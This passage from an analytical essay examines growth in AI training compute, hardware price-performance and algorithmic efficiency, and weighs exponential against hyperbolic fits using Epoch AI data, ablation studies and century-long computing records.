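Training compute varies widely among models from the same year. In Epoch AI's current table, models from 2017 range from about 2 × 10^15 to 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a factor of more than 350,000. At the trend's growth rate of 4.1 times a year, compute takes about nine years to grow by that much. The choice of models can therefore change the estimated growth rate a lot, particularly the choice among the models that used the most compute, because there are few of them.

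In 2024 Epoch AI began to define frontier models as those among the ten largest when they came out. Their training compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7). A line with one kink fitted much better than a straight one, and showed growth slowing to a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018 (3.6 to 4.9). The date of the slowdown is uncertain (80% interval October 2016 to August 2019). A hyperbola fitted worse than either line.

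The computation used to train the very large models in the 2022 study doubled every 9.9 months, so it grew only 2.3-fold a year. That group starts in late 2015 with systems already far above the general trend, so its growth is measured from a high starting point. The top-ten definition starts in 2010 with small academic models and includes the rapid growth that followed.

Epoch AI's estimate that training computation grew 4.2 times a year after 2018 leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a closely related program. Both used far more computation than anything else in 2017, mostly to play games that generated training data. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3 times a year (2.8 to 4.1). Because they are very high points in late 2017, they pull up the end of the earlier trend and the start of the later one, so growth looks faster before them and slower afterward. They matter less if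 the fitted line is also allowed to jump at the break, in which case later growth is 4.8 times a year without them and about 4.4 with them.

The same effect explains much of the difference between OpenAI's and Lyzhov's findings, because AlphaGo Zero came near the end of the period OpenAI studied and at the start of the period Lyzhov studied.

The AlphaGo programs do not account for the whole slowdown. The largest other model of 2016, Google's translation system GNMT, used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier. GPT-3 came three years and eight months after GNMT and used 47 times as much. Comparing single models is a crude way to measure growth, but the difference is large.

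There is also some doubt about how much computation was used to train the AlphaGo programs. The 300,000-fold increase that OpenAI reported implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, more than 200 times lower, and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, without giving a reason alongside the figures. Leaving out the computation used to play the games might produce numbers that low. At the new value, AlphaGo Zero used less computation than GNMT and is no longer an outlier.

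Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available. Once researchers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing machines. Training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. At the speed and utilisation assumed for Image GPT, 100 V100 GPUs would take about a month to perform 10^22 FLOP.

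Language models went through a similar change later. Their training compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but growth among the ten largest slowed to a factor of about 5 a year from mid-2020, after they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Temporary catch-up growth in one field can therefore be mistaken for a faster long-term trend.

### How much came from better hardware

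If training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, it grows by a factor of about 80,000 (4.1^8) over the eight years from 2013 to 2021. The 90% interval for the annual growth rate gives a range of 35,000 to 200,000.

Price-performance rose roughly tenfold over the same period, according to Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs. If developers had kept hardware budgets, run lengths and utilisation constant, training compute would also have grown tenfold. The remaining factor of 8,000 came from larger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips. Price-performance contributed about 3.3 of the 16.3 doublings in training compute, or a fifth.

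The tenfold figure somewhat understates the hardware gain, because it is for FP32, and developers moved to FP16 and tensor cores during these years. That change brought an average eightfold speedup, which raises the hardware gain to a factor of 80 and leaves a factor of 1,000 to explain. Even on this generous count, hardware provided less than 40% of the doublings.

Direct estimates of cost support the larger hardware figure. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). If the computation grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, each dollar bought about 1.75 times as much computation every year. Over eight years that compounds to a factor of nearly 90, close to the 80 above, though the agreement may be partly coincidence because the periods differ.

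An earlier estimate, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), found that cost grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. It is less useful as a check because it combined training compute with the trend in GPU price-performance, which nearly repeats the division by ten.

The cost of a training run can mean the price of the hardware or the value that the hardware loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues mainly used the lost value, plus the cost of energy. They assumed that chips lose value as better ones appear, keeping 72% of their value after a year, so a three-month run uses up about 8% of the chips' value. Training GPT-4 cost about $40 million in lost hardware value and energy, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

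The cost of a training run and the purchase cost of its hardware can grow at different rates, because a longer run uses up more of the hardware's value but does not require more hardware. The purchase cost of frontier hardware grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, about as fast as the cost of the runs. Both figures exclude staff costs, which made up 29% to 49% of total development cost in the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

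Based on annual growth rates from Epoch AI, more chips contributed about 40% of the growth in training computation among frontier models since 2018, longer runs about a third, and faster chips the rest. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 1.6 if the data start in 2017, when tensor cores arrived.

Once a better chip exists, any developer can buy it and get more computation for the same money. A developer who relies on a larger budget has to find that money again for the next run, and even more to keep growing. A researcher whose budget and schedule stayed the same from 2013 to 2021 would have gained a factor of 10 to 80 in computation, far less than 80,000.

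Spending on training also cannot outgrow the economy for long. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, while the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, and inferred that absolute limits were far away. If the cost of one run grew by a factor of 2.4 each year from GPT-4's $40 million in 2023, it would reach $1 trillion in 2034.

### Growth since 2021

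Training compute kept growing at about the same rate until at least mid-2025. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 notable models released between 2010 and September 2025 and found growth of 4.7 times a year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), although its headline figure is 4.4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives growth of 5 times a year (interval 4 to 6) for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The compute used in the largest known training run grew 4.2 times a year, from 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in July 2025.

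The trend after that is less clear. A year later, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run, although growth of four or five times a year would have produced one of at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may well have trained larger models without publishing enough detail for an estimate, but at least one, OpenAI, also departed from its earlier rate of growth. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, broke the pattern. Continuing it would have required about 10^27 FLOP. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and disappointed many people.

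Spending on compute is still growing quickly, by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026. These totals include the cost of running models for customers as well as training them, so they do not show how fast individual training runs have grown. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, faster than the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues found for the years since 2016.

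The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computation used in the largest training runs has grown. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier language model runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At these rates, the computation used in the largest run can grow about 3.5 times a year if the run keeps the same share of the world's chips. To sustain growth of 5 times a year, that share would have to rise by about 40% every year.

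Developers will also soon be unable to increase training compute by making runs longer. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and it expects training runs for frontier language models to reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). After that, developers would need to add chips faster than before to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

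## Algorithmic efficiency: historical comparisons and controlled experiments

Researchers have used two methods to measure how much computation better algorithms save. Some compare models published in different years, while others train models and change one innovation at a time. For language models over roughly the same decade, comparisons of published models gave a 22,000-fold saving, while experiments on very small models gave a saving of less than 100-fold. Much of the difference seems to come from model size, so the trend is harder to extrapolate than a single doubling time suggests.

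### Matching AlexNet

AlexNet includes the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took this as a fixed target. They trained newer networks, mostly from existing open-source code, and counted the computation up to the point where each one matched AlexNet:

computation = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes through the data

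The networks that set a record for efficiency were as follows. Each figure is the factor by which the network improved on AlexNet.

| Network | Year | Fewer passes | Fewer FLOP per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
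| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, for example, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the passes.

A 44-fold saving in seven years means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months. At that pace it would have grown 64-fold from 2013 to 2021, although the data stop in 2019. Efficiency doubled about every 11 months in the roughly two years to GoogLeNet, then about every 18 months over the next five years, which brought the remaining tenfold gain. Hyperbolic growth would have sped up rather than slowed, but six networks are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

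The total saving depends on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the saving would have been 30-fold if its designers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also used a smoother learning-rate schedule for the newer networks, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

They still consider the factor of 44 an underestimate, because the method cannot count progress that makes a result possible for the first time, such as AlexNet's own advantage over earlier systems. The pace also varied by task. Efficiency doubled every 17 months for a harder ImageNet target, but every six months in machine translation, where the Transformer matched a 2014 system with about 60 times less computation.

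### One equation for 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied on test results instead of retraining old models. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, most of them from published papers, and fitted a single equation to all of them. It starts from a known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

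L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues replaced N with Ne^(gt) and D with De^(ht), where t is the publication date, so each parameter and token counts for more in a newer model. They therefore credit algorithms when a newer model has a lower loss than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

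Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years. The best estimate was a doubling every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). At that rate, efficiency would grow about 2,800-fold from 2013 to 2021, though the interval runs from about 100-fold to 2.6 million-fold. The ten equations that predicted best gave a similar median doubling time of 7.8 months.

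The well-known figure of 22,000 comes from extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023, though later writers often give the period as 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and noted that they never observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They also could not separate better algorithms from better training text, so their "algorithmic progress" includes both.

The equation has exponential growth built in, so a good fit is not evidence against a hyperbola. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by allowing one rate before a chosen year and another after it. Progress was faster after every cutoff they tried from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was large for 2017 and slight for the others. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that their data could easily have missed a smaller one.

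### Bias in the historical method

The equation also wrongly treats all laboratories as equally efficient at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the computation needed for a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows why this matters. If laboratories with better algorithms also tend to use more data, the equation, which includes only data, attributes the gains from both to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms instead let laboratories use less data, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

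Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress may be too high. The exponent for data, β, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in their fit. The estimated rate has β in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too high.

If this correction applied to the whole trend, the doubling time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the gain from 2013 to 2021 would shrink to a factor of about 2.4. That seems too low, given the 60-fold saving in translation within three years. Whitfill describes the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data.

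Anson Ho, a joint lead author of the 2024 study, nevertheless called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, the 2024 method now gives a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Over eight years, the lower end compounds to a factor of 26 and the upper end to hundreds of trillions, so the method can barely distinguish one growth curve from another.

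Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided part of the problem by comparing models that share a training recipe. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each in four sizes, to estimate how much the score rises with training compute alone. It rose by 0.168 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute.

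Among the most capable models, the score at fixed compute rose by 0.297 points a year. Algorithmic progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. Estimates of this factor ranged from 1 to 50, largely because the newest Llama generation implied a much smaller return to computation and therefore much faster algorithmic progress. Because the Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, the result is a better guide to recent years than to 2013–2021. The calculation also assumes that algorithms save the same proportion of computation at every scale, which Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test.

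### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and later revised their results. They began with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a model with an older version and measuring how much worse the model performed. The model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 1/50,000 as many as GPT-3. For each change, they measured the compute-equivalent gain at a loss of 5.3, where a model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it had to choose among 200 equally likely ones.

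Most of the gains were small. A newer way of rescaling the numbers inside the network reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula applied to each artificial neuron's output) by 1.17. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

When Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four changes at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. It would have been 3.55 if the gains from each change multiplied, as forecasters often assume. They suggest that the parts of a model suit each other, so an old part might work worse in a modern model than in the one it was designed for. Reverting one part alone would then reduce efficiency by more than that part's share of the overall progress.

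They did the same for a longer period, starting from the LSTM. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can access all earlier tokens directly and weight each by its relevance. Together, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7.

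The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from smooth curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. The combined gain from the four smaller changes may therefore be fairly close to the product of their separate gains, but the longer comparison falls well short with either method.

Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other papers for three improvements they had not tested: a factor of 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Multiplying these by the gains from the improvements they had tested gave a total of 76, almost 300 times less than 22,000.

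### A gap that widens with scale

Scale could explain the missing factor. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computation, from 7.9 times at about 10^15 FLOP to 29 times at about 10^17 FLOP. Extrapolating to the larger models of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77 times.

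In the fitted curves, the loss above a floor of 1.9, which no model can beat, falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for an LSTM and C^(−0.089) for a Transformer like the original one, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of these two amounts, so it grows as C^0.33 and doubles whenever compute grows about eightfold.

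A second innovation, a new rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, also becomes more valuable with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra computation for a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended a more even split between a larger model and more data. With ten times the computation, the older rule makes the model 5.4 times as large, and the newer one makes it 2.8 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate how much computation the newer rule saves, and did not train models to measure it.

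They then extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360, down from 6,930 in the first version of the paper. The first two factors, which depend on scale, multiply to about 1,300 and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

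A 3,360-fold gain since 2012 averages about 2.1-fold a year, or 380-fold over eight years at that rate. But the gain was uneven. The baseline is a generic LSTM of a kind already available in 2012, so in this account nearly all the progress came with the Transformer in 2017 and the growth in computation afterwards. The Chinchilla rule came too late to contribute before 2022.

The gains are far smaller when compute is held at a small, fixed amount. Gundlach and colleagues estimate they could be as little as 20-fold over a decade at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would provide. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency grew 21,400-fold for models that kept up with the compute frontier, doubling every 7 months, compared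 with 155-fold for models held at 10^18 FLOP, doubling every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain still came from the Transformer.

### Why the trends cannot simply be multiplied

If the compute saved by a better algorithm depends on scale, the compute-equivalent gain is a function of compute rather than a single number. Gundlach and colleagues define it as the function f for which a new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old one with compute C. A historical trend gives one value of f for each year's models, which differ in size as well as date.

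The rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more computation every year and never changes the algorithm. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the developer's algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, it stays at a factor of two, which is 0% growth. Both figures are correct, but the developer would notice no improvement in efficiency.

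Growth in "effective compute" is often calculated by multiplying growth in training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by 25, the efficiency gain up to 2018, to get 7.5 million. Ho and colleagues multiplied a million-fold growth in compute by a 22,000-fold efficiency gain to get 22 billion. Forecasters cannot extend the two factors as independent trends, because part of the efficiency gain came from the growth in compute. The product can still describe how far a particular model is ahead of an old one.

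For example, if training compute grows fivefold a year, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens by about 70% a year under the C^0.33 rule, without any new ideas. Limited chip supply may slow compute growth to 3.5-fold a year, in which case the lead would widen by about 51% a year, and if compute stopped growing, the lead would stay constant.

The rule also affects the search for hyperbolic growth. Raising an exponential or a hyperbola to a constant power gives another curve of the same type, and the new hyperbola has the same singularity date. A measured acceleration in algorithmic efficiency could therefore simply reflect an acceleration in training compute, so counting both as separate evidence for a hyperbola would be a mistake.

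A single invention can also make effective compute look superexponential. Suppose training compute C doubles every 5.9 months and developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Measured against the LSTM, effective compute jumps and then grows as C^1.33, doubling about every 4.4 months. This growth is piecewise exponential with one break, but someone who fitted a smooth curve through the whole period would see a shrinking doubling time and might expect it to keep shrinking.

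### How far to trust the experiments

These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues projected the results to more than 10^22 FLOP. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho called this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", but he still gave the argument considerable weight.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. When they held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

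The comparison could also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the models they compared handled only 128 tokens at a time, and Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts.

Other evidence on scale is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but a 2022 study of translation found little difference between designs. From historical data, Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain was only 6.6 times at 10^22 FLOP (95% interval 3.2 to 28), far below the experiments' 352. This is only weak evidence against the experiments, because Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer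 reduces the loss by the same proportion at every scale.

Scale may matter more for mixture-of-experts models than Gundlach and colleagues allowed. They assumed a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20 times at 10^20. Both found that the gain grows with computation. If these studies are right, the developer in the earlier example would make some progress even when measured against an ordinary Transformer, though again only by spending more on computation.

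### Better data

The experiments' largest omission is training data, for which Gundlach and colleagues used only a rough figure from other papers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data with training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. They took one public model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better datasets reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

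Together, the two produced an improvement by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This is only a third of the 44-fold improvement that multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give. Patel and Han nevertheless regard the two kinds of progress as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in benchmark scores need not multiply as savings in computation.

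Their annual rate is about half of Ho and colleagues' factor of three. One likely reason is that they tested only Transformers, so their comparison leaves out the biggest jump of the previous decade. Patel and Han also warn that clean data may matter more for small models, which have little capacity to waste. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at small scale but hurt performance when enough computation was available. Some innovations may therefore become less valuable with scale and others more valuable.

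There is also evidence of progress at a fixed and much larger scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The Epoch AI essay puts the implied gain at a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Both models are Transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, so neither the LSTM baseline nor larger training runs can explain the improvement.

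Better data is a plausible explanation, but it makes efficiency gains harder to measure. Small models can learn from text that larger models generate, and the usual estimates leave out the computation used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from with about 3% of the training computation, but the larger model had to be trained first.

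Ho's own best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability, including post-training, now falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimated efficiency gains are smaller for running models than for training them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that algorithms cut the cost of achieving a given benchmark score by about a factor of three a year in 2024 and 2025, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

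Forecasters who expect computation to stop growing might therefore lower their estimates of future algorithmic progress, since past rates partly reflected larger training runs. But Forethought points out that the effect of scale can also be a reason to raise those estimates. If some innovations only become useful above a certain scale, today's much larger runs may have made available improvements that earlier researchers could not have found, and past rates are weak evidence of how large those improvements are.

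## Century-long records of computing performance

Records of GPUs, training runs and algorithms cover a few decades at most. The case for hyperbolic growth in computing comes from much longer series, some of which begin with nineteenth-century mechanical calculators. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such series and concluded that all had grown faster than exponentially.

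### Six series that outgrew the exponential

The data came from a large historical database that Koh and Magee published in 2006. They sorted technologies by whether they store, carry or process information. Each task has one series for performance and another for performance per dollar. A series can therefore span several technologies. The series for calculation speed runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, while storage runs from punch cards to optical disks. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century.

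Nagy and colleagues followed Koh and Magee in keeping only the data points that improved on all earlier ones. This makes gaps in the database matter less, because the analysis needs only the best machine of each period.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series and found roughly exponential growth in all six. Such a fit assumes that the trend really is straight and that the errors are independent of each other. Nagy and colleagues checked the errors and found that neither assumption held. They replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

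y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here α sets the curve's level, β its pace and λ its shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve approaches the exponential e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and hyperbolic if λ is negative. The hyperbola is [Bk(T − t)]^(−1/B), where B = −λ and k = β.

They also allowed the errors at two dates, t and t′, to be correlated:

covariance = σ² e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

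Records set close together share much of their error, but the shared error falls to almost nothing for records set much further apart than ρ. Without this term, a chance run of good machines could look like a change in the growth rate.

The estimate of λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series. The doubling time at the current growth rate is ln 2 × [1 + λ(α + βt)]/β, which falls by 0.69 × |λ| years each year. If λ is −0.1 and a series doubles every eight years in 1900, it doubles about once a year by 2000, and its doubling time reaches zero in 2015.

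That date is very sensitive to λ. If λ were −0.08 and everything else about 1900 were the same, the singularity would move to 2044. Nagy and colleagues calculated a date for each series from −(α + 1/λ)/β, but judged the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

### The hyperbola against its rivals

Nagy and colleagues then fitted the same data with two other superexponential curves, a double exponential and a piecewise exponential with a single kink at the best-fitting date.

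The piecewise exponential had a better BIC than the hyperbola in every series except bandwidth not adjusted for cost, even though it has one more parameter. The hyperbola had a better BIC than the double exponential in four of the six series. The differences among these three models were too small for a clear ranking, and a second criterion, which penalizes extra parameters less, gave similar results. The plain exponential was the only model that did clearly worse than the others.

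The evidence for a kink may be slightly weaker than it looks. Nagy and colleagues used a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. If there is no kink, its date has no meaning, so the standard version of the test tends to find kinks too easily. This affects the choice between one exponential and two, but not the separate finding that λ is negative.

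The study supports the claim that growth in computing performance sped up at some point in the past century or so, but it does not settle whether this happened smoothly or in one step. Nagy and colleagues expected the piecewise exponential to forecast badly, because a trend that has changed once may change again and the model does not predict when. They also warned that a curve chosen for its fit to old data may not predict new data.

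Their appendix offers a possible reason for a curve of this form. Suppose an innovation needs many separate advances and is complete only when the last one arrives. If these advances are roughly independent, the probability F(t) that the innovation has arrived by time t usually takes one of three standard shapes. Suppose also that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probability that all of these technologies have arrived is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns products into sums, so unit cost is proportional to −ln F(t). Performance is the inverse of cost, which gives the curve above.

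The derivation allows λ to be negative, zero or positive, so it gives no independent reason to expect a hyperbola. A negative λ also implies a date by which every advance must have arrived, which is a strange assumption about inventions.

*The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011), an extended abstract from the same year, defended hyperbolas against the objection that nothing can become infinite. They argued that a hyperbola cannot continue past its singularity, so anyone who detects one knows that the trend must change before then. Their precedent is world population, which closely followed a hyperbola until falling fertility broke the trend. On this interpretation, a hyperbolic fit is a warning that growth will change by the date of the singularity at the latest, and possibly decades earlier.

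### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used a different curve for the best-known chart of this kind, which shows the calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil fitted twentieth-century machines with

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the formula gives 10^−5 calculations per second, or about one a day. It gives 2.5 billion in 2000, and in 2023 it gives 10^16, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. The implied doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

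Kurzweil derived double-exponential growth from a simple model. He assumed that computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that computers add to that knowledge in proportion to their power. Then dW/dt = cW, so W grows exponentially. If the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = ce^(at)W, and W grows double-exponentially.

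The same appendix shows that knowledge would grow hyperbolically if dW/dt were proportional to W², or to any power of W above one. Kurzweil rejected this because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data matched a double exponential. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales think the first reason rests on a misunderstanding of what a hyperbola predicts. Their results also weaken the second, since the hyperbola fitted better than the double exponential more often than not.

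### The extension to 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a LessWrong post, updated the chart with AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card capable of 21.5 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, or about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000. The post considered the trend unbroken since 1900, estimated the current doubling time at 0.93 years and projected that price-performance would rise about 1,000-fold by 2030. An ordinary exponential would give about a tenfold rise.

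The contributor argued that studies which find doubling times of two to three years cover a single technology, the GPU, as it matures, and that a new technology would bring computing back to the long-run trend, as earlier ones had.

The figure of 1,000 is too high even for this curve. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a factor of about 180, and Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, gives about 260. When a commenter asked to see the fit, the contributor said it was "eyeballed" and that the real gain might be nearer 100-fold.

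The new point also lies far below the original formula. Kurzweil's 10^16 for 2023 is more than 100 times what the RX 7600 delivers per $1,000, and the formula reaches the card's level in 2016. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) found a similar hundredfold shortfall in the data Kurzweil published later. A gap that size is easy to overlook on a chart covering about twenty powers of ten.

Several commenters criticized the data. The contributor's table mixed performance figures for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and labelled the RX 7600's FP32 speed as FP8. One commenter pointed out that it also listed Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion operations per second in FP8, when its tensor cores can do 661 trillion. Another raised physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The contributor answered that prices could keep falling even if chips stopped getting faster.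 That is true, but there is also a minimum cost to making a chip.

A former chip designer argued that progress had become slower than exponential. In Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware of each period, price-performance rose 100-fold in the 6 years from 1997, but the next 100-fold rise took 9 years and the one after that took 11. If the list is right, the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 1.7 years. But AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) called the list dubious, because many entries lacked proper citations and its latest price was less than a tenth of any that AI Impacts could find.

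Better data now exist for the first years of the projection. Epoch AI estimates growth of 49% a year for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Over seven years, that rate would give a factor of 16 (9 to 35 across the 90% interval). This is somewhat above the contributor's exponential but far below 1,000, which would require growth of 168% a year.

Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Even at that faster pace, performance per dollar would grow only 93-fold in seven years.

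The comparison is slightly unfair because Epoch AI averages over all purchases, whereas Kurzweil plotted the best machines. The best value in Epoch AI's data is Google's TPU v6e, first sold in 2024. At its estimated cost to Google, $1,000 buys about 4.5 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second, a fiftieth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for that year.

### A break in the 1940s

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how fast 253 devices could perform standard tasks. His unit of computing power was the speed of a person working by hand, who might add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a given calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

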